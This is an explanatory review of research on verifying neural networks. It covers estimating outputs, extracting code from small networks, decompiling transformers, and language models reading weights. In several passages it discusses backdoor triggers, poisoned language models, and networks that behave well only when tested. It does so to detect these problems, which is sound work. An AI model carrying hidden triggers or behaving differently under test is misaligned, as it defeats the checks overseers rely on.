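In 2025, the Center set itself a more exact goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that every network has an explanation roughly no longer than its list of weights, and that an algorithm given this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. People need not be able to read the explanation. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not fully defined. Roughly, it means that the algorithm may never assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred checked inputs, a sampler estimates an average of 1. A mechanistic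 estimate that started at 0 stays close to 0 until someone supplies a reason why other inputs should give 1 too. This rule is meant for networks that behave well only when tested.

The Center has a working algorithm for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks made only of simple layers, like those with ReLU units, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm resembles bound propagation, but it passes averages from layer to layer instead of limits. For example, if a ReLU unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without sampling that its output averages 1/√(2π), about 0.40. The algorithm also tracks how the units vary together in pairs and, for more accuracy, in threes and fours.

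For networks of a fixed depth and large width n, they prove that the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, they compared the two using the same amount of computation. The method's error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

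The algorithm's advantage over sampling was especially clear for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero.

Training is the obstacle because it gives the weights structure that the algorithm doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues say their method would not work well throughout training, and that analyzing trained networks will probably require a record of how training went. In 2025, the Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final set of weights was trained.

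### Stuck at 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The models the Center has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The version for two numbers has 10 parameters. Its output changes along straight lines, so researchers could check each region between the lines. With a handful of operations, they estimated an error rate of one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The version for three numbers has 32 parameters, and they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less fully understand the model.

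The version for ten numbers has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen before the most recent one. This helped them build a different network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other units have many strong connections, and the small errors in each approximation build up. The Center has publicly challenged others to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

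Mistral Large 4 has about 2.4 billion times as many parameters as the network the Center could not explain. Verifiers have proved properties of networks far larger than that one, but mostly for small regions of inputs, whereas the Center wants to explain a network's average behaviour over all inputs.

### What an estimate gives up

Unlike a valid proof, an estimate can be wrong about the mathematical system it describes. The error may go unnoticed, because there may be no data on very rare events to check the estimate against. The Center replies with a conjecture that whenever a presumption of independence fails, there is a reason, which someone could find and add to the argument. Even if the conjecture is true, people may not find the reason in time.

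An adversary could make this worse by scrambling a program or a network's weights. According to the Center, most cryptographers believe this can be done so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from reading the scrambled version than from running it. Two parts of a scrambled network could look unrelated and still act together. The Center proposes watching the whole of training and recording structure as it forms, but this helps only with networks whose training was observed.

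The estimator also has to rely on the explanation it receives without checking it. The Center accepts this, and says that checking could multiply the computation by the number of parameters. So, unlike with a machine-checked proof, it matters who supplied the explanation.

Triggers pose a further difficulty. To catch a model that misbehaves only in special circumstances, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution of inputs that gives every possible prompt some probability. But if all 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the probability that a random prompt triggers a backdoor that responds to only one of them is 10^−5,000. An estimate would have to be extraordinarily precise to distinguish that from zero, yet an attacker who knows the prompt can use it every time.

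The argument for estimates is that safety usually doesn't require a proof. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10^−18 per answer, a billion answers a day would produce one about every three million years, and few people would insist on zero. A proof that the chance is zero may be too long to use, or may be impossible because the chance is tiny but not zero. For accidents, a reliable estimate would be enough. But a low average gives little protection against someone who chooses the inputs or has tampered with the weights, and a proof that covers every input is much more useful there.

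## How can code be read out of a small trained network?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids proofs about networks by running programs in their place, but those programs must first be extracted from the networks. Tegmark demonstrated such an extraction for binary addition in his 2023 talk. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, describe MIPS, a fully automatic extraction method, and test it on 62 tasks.

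### From a network to a table

MIPS starts from examples of inputs and outputs and trains a recurrent network on them. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and carries a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At each step it computes

h′ = f(h, x) and y = g(h′),

where h is the old hidden state, x is the item it has just read, h′ is the new hidden state and y is the output. Both f and g are small ReLU networks.

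If the hidden state takes only a limited number of values, the network is a finite state machine, a device with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. This table is already a program, though a clumsy one. MIPS has to find the states and then replace the table with a shorter program.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, since a small one leaves less to explain. Five whole numbers describe each candidate: the number of values in its hidden state, and the width and depth of both f and g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations by simplicity. It trains five copies of each candidate it tries, from different random starts, and jumps to more complex candidates until a copy gets every test answer right. Then it searches back for the simplest candidate that also succeeds. For 16 of the 62 tasks,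 a hidden state of one value was enough, and the largest had 81. When the task was to repeat the item from k steps earlier, the smallest network's hidden state had k + 1 values, just enough to store the current item and the k before it.

Even the smallest network has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. A network that keeps a running total could store −3.7 times the total and divide by −3.7 at the end. The next step removes this kind of disguise. Suppose the hidden state follows the rule h′ = Wh + Vx + b, and g begins by multiplying h′ by a matrix U. For any invertible matrix A, one can make the replacements

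W → AWA⁻¹, V → AV, b → Ab, U → UA⁻¹.

The network now stores Ah instead of h, and its outputs stay the same because A⁻¹ undoes A. MIPS chooses A to make W as close to diagonal as possible, which means the stored numbers affect each other as little as possible. Finally, it rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrate the clean-up on a network that adds the last five numbers in a list. Without it, MIPS produces a program with lines such as "next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480". With it, the program copies each variable's value to the next, and the output is a + b + c + d + e.

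MIPS then runs the network on its training examples, records the hidden states, and looks for one of two patterns. If the network stores bits, the hidden states form tight clusters, with two clusters for one bit, four for two bits, and so on. If it stores whole numbers, they lie on a grid, usually a slanted one with gaps. The grid is easy to find when the network stores a single number. For example, if the observed values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the distances between them are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × k + 0.2, where k is the stored number and equals 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several stored numbers, MIPS does the same using areas or volumes instead of distances.

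To extract bits, MIPS must also match each cluster to a combination of bit values. It tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320, but four allow about 21 trillion, so this part of the method suits only networks with very small memories.

The functions f and g are now tables of bits or whole numbers, and the last step is symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits each table. A table of bits always has a formula that lists every case in which the answer is 1. If the answer depends only on how many of the inputs are 1, MIPS also tries a formula based on that count and keeps the shorter one. For whole numbers, it first tries a weighted sum with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols until one fits 100 data points. MIPS then puts the formulas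 into a template with a loop and prints the result as Python.

### The adder

For binary addition, the network reads two numbers from right to left, one digit of each per step. The 10,000 hidden states that Michaud and colleagues plotted form four clusters, which stand for two bits. One is the digit to write down and the other is the carry. MIPS found these rules for updating them:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
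next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the digits just read, b is the carry and a is the output digit. The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Both rules depend only on how many of the three bits are 1:

| Ones among the two digits and the old carry | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To add 3 and 6, which are 0011 and 0110 in binary, the program works from right to left. It reads 1 and 0 and writes 1. It then reads 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. Next it reads 0 and 1, which make two with the carry, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again. Finally, it reads 0 and 0 and writes the carried 1. The result is 1001, which is 9. The network learned this procedure, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder, from examples alone.

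Michaud and colleagues wrote the Dafny proof of this program by hand. One can see why such a proof is short. After i steps,

(number written so far) + 2ⁱ × carry = (last i digits of the first number) + (last i digits of the second).

The equation holds at the start, when everything is zero. In each row of the table, the ones on the left add up to the output digit plus twice the new carry. Multiplying that by 2ⁱ shows that if the equation holds after i steps, it holds after i + 1, so a proof of a few lines covers numbers of every length.

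The same argument would not work for the network, because its hidden states only come close to the centres of the four clusters. Over a million digits, the small errors might build up until a state fell into the wrong cluster. The program avoids this problem because its carry is exactly 0 or 1. Its specification still needs some care, because the printed program stops after ten digits and drops any final carry, so it computes 1,023 + 1 as 0.

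### Which tasks worked

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, which solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 remained unsolved.

Each side had an advantage in this comparison. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to guess the rule from one pair of ten-item lists, whereas each network trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples at a time. But GPT-4 Turbo had been trained on a great deal of human-written code, and MIPS used none. Michaud and colleagues say that their benchmark can never show that MIPS outperforms a language model, and that they wanted to know whether MIPS solves some tasks on which a language model fails. Language models have improved so much since then that the 13 tasks are poor evidence about what current ones can't do.

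The solved tasks include sums of recent numbers, delays, and step-by-step simulations of an object moving under gravity or on a spring. Small changes to a task could make the method fail. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and it extracted a running total that wraps around at 3 but not at any number from 4 to 8. In all these cases the network had learned the task perfectly, so the failures were in the extraction.

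Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for failure. The first is that the hidden states are sometimes almost on a grid, but noise or the bends in f blur them, so MIPS assigns a few to the wrong point and the resulting table has a few wrong entries. A person can often see the rule despite these errors, but an exact search finds no short formula because none also fits the wrong entries. This happened on the task of subtracting one absolute value from another.

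The other reason is that some networks don't work with a fixed list of states. When the task was to report which number had appeared most often so far, the networks stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent. A program that used decimal numbers could represent them, but it would bring back the rounding errors that make proofs about networks unreliable.

The success rate of about half also applies only to a selected group of tasks. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which training failed to reach 100% accuracy, because they wanted to test the extraction rather than the training. That is reasonable for their purpose, but people use networks mainly for tasks where perfect accuracy is out of reach. Tasks such as recognising faces or translating may have no exact table for the clean-up to reveal, in which case a method that needs one would fail even on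 a network that does the job well.

Michaud and colleagues called their work a modest first attempt. They listed next steps, including decimal quantities, automatic proofs, much larger networks and other architectures such as transformers. Researchers have since moved on to transformers, and some have used language models to read the weights.

### Copying what a network does

MIPS analyzes the network's internals, whereas some older extraction methods mainly query the network or copy its behavior.

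Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted finite state machines from recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). They used a classic algorithm that builds a state machine from the answers to queries, and took the answers from the network. The algorithm checks whether the network accepts a string by running the network on it. It checks a proposed machine by comparing it with a coarse map of the network's hidden states. A disagreement either shows that the map is too coarse or produces a string that the machine classifies differently from the network. One network, trained to recognise email addresses, made no mistakes on its training or test examples, but the extraction found that it accepted strings such as "25.net", which has no @ sign.

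In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues extracted formulas instead. They trained networks to predict how objects move by computing a message for each pair of objects and adding up the messages that each object receives. Training favoured messages made of very few numbers, and symbolic regression on those numbers recovered known force laws. On simulations of dark matter, it produced a new formula that was less accurate than the network on data similar to the training examples but more accurate on data unlike them. The formula was thus better than the network in one respect, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope extracted code will be.

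VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), comes closest to pure imitation. It starts with a network that plays a game and trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, to choose the same moves. The tree then plays by itself, and the network supplies the right move for each position the tree reaches, so the tree also learns to recover from its own mistakes. Training gives more weight to positions where a wrong move would do more harm. For a simple version of the video game Pong, Bastani and his colleagues proved that the resulting tree never loses. The proof is feasible because each path through the tree is a short list of conditions leading to a definite move, and a solver can combine these paths with the rules of the game.

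Imitation can work for a network of any size, because it doesn't matter how tangled the weights are. But the copy can reflect only behaviour that was observed. If the network responds to a secret trigger or handles a rare emergency well, a tree trained on ordinary games will probably reproduce neither behaviour. Leaving out the trigger response is an advantage if the tree replaces the network, but a serious problem if people use the tree to judge whether the network is safe. Leaving out the emergency response is a loss in both cases.

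The weights, by contrast, determine how the network responds to every input, including those nobody has tried. In practice, though, methods that examine the network's internals often depend on examples too. MIPS finds its clusters by running the network on training data, so it would miss a state that only a rare input produces. Someone who works from the weights alone can't tell what the inputs and outputs stand for, because the weights don't record it.

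### Giving the job to a language model

Tegmark and Omohundro's second route uses another AI system to read the weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this for some small networks. They printed the weights as text and asked the model questions such as which game a network had learned to play. They also asked it to repair networks and to write new ones without training.

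Other researchers checked these claims within weeks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. It used more attempts and fixed the grading rules in advance.

| Question about the network | Weights | Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Kundu, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which game does it play? | 14,000–17,000 | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
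| Which shape does it draw? | 24,000–28,000 | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which language did it learn from? | 7 million | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which of two chatbots flatters its users? | 270 million each | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

The two studies used different networks, so the figures don't show which model reads better. The results are uneven, and the reasoning behind the answers makes the successes look narrower. Claude answered "English" in all 15 language attempts, so the five correct answers came from a default answer. In the game experiment, the networks received the 128 bytes of an old console's memory. Claude correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, then compared them with remembered maps of what each byte stores, such as the position of the ball. That worked for Pong and usually for Breakout. Claude recognised Freeway mainly from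 the output layer, which favoured every action that moves up. For Ms. Pac-Man it remembered no map that fitted, and all five answers were wrong.

Claude did better on questions about structure. The language networks were small transformers, and Kundu had measured which of their attention heads copy earlier text. Claude included the right head in its answer in all 15 attempts, by multiplying weight matrices without running the network. It also recognised all ten untrained networks that Kundu mixed in as a control.

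*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found the same split between structure and meaning in image networks. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs of vehicles and animals, as training data. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three fast-food classifiers, and it mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs. However, it named the outputs as if they were in the usual order, and it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. Most of these results come from single runs.

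Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that Astra could name the original four games. It was right in 12 of 12 attempts and did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. They then trained networks on three games not in the original study. Astra usually recovered the layout, such as the nine holes in Whac-A-Mole, but mostly missed the rules a program needs, including which action hits a mole. The layout is easy to find because each first-layer weight belongs to a known square of the board, and people can also see it in a simple heat map.

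### Python from a written network

The same team came closest to the full procedure that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. Astra had written a network that plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. Goworek and colleagues gave the network's 20,486 weights to two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and one running Astra, and asked each to translate the network into Python. They let the agents analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. The translations took about six and four minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

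Both agents also described how the network works, and their descriptions match each other and the design Astra gave when it wrote the weights. The network ignores the bricks and uses only six units in its first layer. Two detect the ball's direction, and the other four compute where it will come down. The second layer then moves the paddle to that spot.

This is much more than naming a game, but the network was unusually easy to decompile. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and many in the second layer are in the hundreds, so the units there switch fully on or off. It is a program in the form of a network, like the ones that Bhattacharjee and colleagues could prove exactly right. A trained Breakout network uses nearly all its weights, and their median size is 0.08. We therefore can't tell from the decompilation results whether a language model could translate a trained network, as the proposal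 requires. Agreement in 49,189 test positions also doesn't prove that the program and the network always agree.

Writing a network from scratch has a similar limit. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without any images, and the results were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gives 82%, and training the same architecture gives 97%. Guessing would give 10%, so Astra evidently encoded something about what digits look like, but its explicit detectors for strokes and loops captured only part of what the task requires.

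### Forty-two tasks

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is meant to measure these abilities more systematically. It has 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Ten of the tasks concern reading, including working out what environment a control network was trained in, finding the copying heads in a transformer, and naming the concept that a round of extra training taught a model. The AI systems may do arithmetic on the weights but not run the network, and software records their calculations to detect attempts to run it.

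On the reading tasks, a version of GPT-6.1 scored 0.928 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and the weakest model, DeepSeek v4-flash, scored 0.470. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because any run that the monitoring software flagged counts as zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had yet. GPT-6.1 had only one run per task.

The models did worse on other parts of the benchmark. In one, the model must judge whether a requested change to a network is impossible or merely difficult, for example because the network never learned the skill. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. In another, the model must produce a smaller version of a network without any data to test it on, and some tasks require it to prove that certain units can never switch on. No model averaged more than 0.24 on this part. Such proofs are a small part of the verification a safety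 case would need, so the low scores matter more for the proposal than the high scores on reading. Even a perfect reading score would show only that a model can identify features of a network, because none of the reading tasks Marasini and colleagues describe requires it to write a program that does the same job as the network.

Training a model specifically to read weights may help. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model with 3 billion parameters that learned to work out from the weights of small transformers what they compute. It reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers it had not seen, with the calculation split into steps and ordinary code carrying out some of them. An earlier version had stuck at 45% because it guessed from the input without processing the weights. Running a transformer would give the right answer every time, so the result is useful mainly as a sign that models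 can learn the first stage of reading weights. They would still have to turn what they read into a description shorter than the network.

Less can be read out of larger networks so far. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them so that a keyword would make them write gibberish. They gave Astra the printed weights of one clean and one poisoned model, with no way to run code. When the poisoned examples were in the training data from the start, Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts. When they were added only at the end of training, it succeeded in 7 of 10, which the researchers don't consider good evidence that it did better than chance. Astra never found the keyword, and when it tried to describe what the model poisoned late does, it mostly concluded that the model stops writing too early.

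## How much of a language model can be turned into code?

Language models are transformers, which are harder to turn into programs than the recurrent networks that MIPS handles. A transformer can use information from every earlier position in the text, so it has no single small state to put in a table. Researchers first needed a programming language whose basic operations match what a transformer's layers do.

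### A programming language for transformers

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, who had extracted state machines from recurrent networks in 2018, introduced such a language, RASP, in 2021. RASP describes attention with two operations, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen explain in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that satisfy a rule. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the marked positions. Other operations work on each position separately, like the layers between attention layers.

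Suppose a program has to report how often each number in the list 1, 5, 1, 2 occurs. With the rule "same number", select produces this table:

| | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Another operation counts the marks in each row, which gives 2, 1, 2, 1. The same short program works for a list of any length.

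In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires the opposite, but Tracr lets researchers test extraction methods on networks whose programs they already know. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two collections of RASP programs for such tests, one of 121 programs written by GPT-4 and one of 86. However, compiled networks are unusually tidy. Their attention is "hard", meaning that each position attends only to the positions the rule selects, whereas trained attention spreads some weight over everything. Friedman and colleagues knew of no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program.

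### Transformers trained to become Python

They therefore restricted the transformer during training, so that the finished network always corresponds to a program. An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output into one shared vector, where different pieces of information overlap. In a Transformer Program, each position instead holds a set of named variables, and each attention head writes its result into a new one. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It learns which key to look for given each query, and copies the value from the nearest position with that key. The layers between the attention layers become lookup tables.

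All of these are either-or choices, but training requires quantities that can be adjusted gradually. Each head therefore starts with a mixture of the available variables and rules, and training slowly shifts the mixture until one option dominates. A converter then translates the network into Python code that computes exactly the same function. Friedman and colleagues trained such programs to sort lists, match brackets, classify text and find names in sentences. They report that the programs performed about as well as standard transformers of comparable size.

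In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested the method more strictly. They trained programs of one to four layers for nine tasks, and counted an answer as right only if every part was right. The table shows the best program for six of the tasks.

| Task | Output tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
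| Sort a list | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Add two numbers, with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Rank values by how often they occur | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The sharpening caused some of the loss. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, one network for addition got 90.50% of its answers right, but the Python extracted from it got 14.16% right. Lee and colleagues later raised the whole-answer score for addition to 76.30% with changes that included balancing long and short numbers better in the training data.

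Even the perfect score for counting was misleading. Lee and colleagues gave the program and its specification to Z3, a solver that searches for violations of logical constraints, and it found that the program fails on seven copies of the number 4, answering 6 at each position instead of 7. The extracted code shows that the program counts to seven correctly, but 7 is missing from its list of possible answers because no training example required it.

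A second program of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values, or about one in 8,000. Lee and colleagues then added training examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all of which gave the right answer for every list. The process that the 2023 plan describes worked as intended in this case. The network became readable code, a solver found a fault, people could see its cause, and an exhaustive check confirmed the repair.

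The ranking task shows that readable code may explain little. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should rank the values 4, 3, 1 but returns 4, 4, 1. One line correctly counts four 4s. The last step multiplies this count and many other variables by learned weights and adds up a score for each possible answer. Without the count, 3 would take second place, by 15.894 to 15.797. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so 4 wins. Each line is easy to read, but the decision depends on a table of learned weights with no evident meaning. Lee and colleagues could explain particular answers but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

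*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design in which the variables can be any numbers, including decimals. Each attention head learns to copy one number from an earlier position, and each small network between the attention layers combines just two numbers. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each small network separately. The method performs comparably to MIPS on tasks that both can handle, and it also works on some tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS could not represent.

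### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Nobody trains commercial language models under such restrictions, so a method for ordinary transformers would be far more useful. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents one for small networks with GPT-2's architecture. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, then deletes as much of the program as possible.

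The rewriting separates what the network has added together. Everything in a transformer's shared vector comes originally from a token or its position, through some sequence of heads and other layers, and the program has a separate variable for each such path. Attention scores multiply a query by a key, so every pair of variables needs its own line. Layer normalisation rescales each vector according to how spread out its numbers are, but the program uses a fixed rescaling instead. If that simplification is valid, the program computes exactly what the network does.

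The number of lines grows rapidly with depth. A network with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. By the same formula, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10^32 lines. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out all the lines by pruning in stages. They remove every part that hardly affects the output and, where they can, replace tables of numbers with simple rules such as "key equals query". The one-layer and four-layer networks had both learned to name the most frequent symbol in a string, and both shrank to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string and pick the symbol with the largest share.

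Another of the extracted programs handles brackets, written as "a" for opening and "b" for closing, with at most four open at once. At each step it has to list the symbols that may come next:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line computes the shares of a's, b's and start markers so far. Shares alone don't reveal how many brackets are open, but every string has exactly one start marker, so

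(share of a − share of b) / (share of start markers) = number of open brackets.

After the start marker and "aab", the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so one bracket is open. The second line allows another bracket to open if fewer than four are open, one to close if any is open, and the string to end if none is. The last two lines turn the result into a prediction. The second line still contains a small neural network, and Huang and colleagues inferred its rule from its outputs for sample inputs.

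The researchers trained networks with up to four layers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's output at every position for at least 90% of random inputs. For 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they found a network that still worked on the longer strings, and they could decompile all eight. The other three tasks were addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. No network trained on those tasks worked on the longer strings, and the researchers could decompile none of them. They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Fourteen of these networks worked on the longer strings, and the researchers could decompile nine of the 14.

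Whether a network can be decompiled also depends partly on chance. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each task, differing only in their random start. They could decompile all ten for sorting, seven for copying, and only one for counting from one number to another.

Six networks were nearly perfect on strings of the training length but poor on most longer ones. The researchers tried to decompile these networks again, requiring the program to match the network only on the shorter strings. This worked for three of them. For the other three, the programs almost never matched the network, even though each task has a simple algorithm and the networks got at least 99.4% of the answers right. Evidently, a network can do a simple task almost perfectly without containing a short program for it, or at least one that this method can find.

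Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data cover so much, including grammar and facts about the world. They find it more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks. One of their extracted programs copies a list that has no repeated items. It first labels each position with the symbol before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current symbol and copies the symbol there. If the list is 4, 10, 9 and the program has just written 10, it finds the position after 10 and writes 9. Other researchers have found attention heads that work this way, called induction heads, in real language models.

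### Networks that are mostly zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for small programs of this kind in transformers trained on real text, in this case Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many units or to use one unit for many concepts.

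The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well when they froze every other unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

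One circuit decides whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which are units or the places where units read and write, and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

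Anyone could write this in a couple of lines of Python. The main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model. This task uses nine of them, so the other 32 may serve other purposes.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text grows. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten symbols but only 0.02 among 100, which is less than a single bracket gives in a short list. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about untested inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the examples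 it came from. The decompiled bracket program described above avoids the mistake by dividing by the share of start markers.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. More complex tasks also produced messier circuits. The second circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the model, and supporting parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

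*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging for sparse models, but turning one into a program would also require explaining how the weights work together.

### Ordinary language models, one prompt at a time

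For models that have already been trained, researchers usually replace the units with features that are easier to label. A transcoder is a stand-in for one layer, like those that Ladner and Althoff checked. It computes feature activations a₁, a₂, … from the layer's input x and adds up a fixed vector d for each active feature:

layer(x) ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

A replacement model is the original model with each layer between the attention layers replaced by its transcoder. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a version in which each feature can write to several later layers. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. If a feature has activation 3 and connects to a later feature with weight 0.5, it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to that later feature.

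Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this method produced circuits for a variety of behaviours in commercial models, which are far more capable than any sparse model. They also point out two limitations. The graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens, though later work has made some progress on this. The connections between features are also very noisy across all prompts, so clear circuits appear only for one prompt at a time. Gao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but both limitations matter a great deal for extracting a program. An attribution graph resembles a debugger's record of a single run. It shows which steps led to one answer, whereas a program also has to specify what happens on every other input. Graphs that cover a behaviour more generally can become very large. Gao and colleagues cite earlier circuits, built from similar features,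 with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

Critics also doubt whether such explanations describe the model. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which a plausible explanation turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing inside the model.

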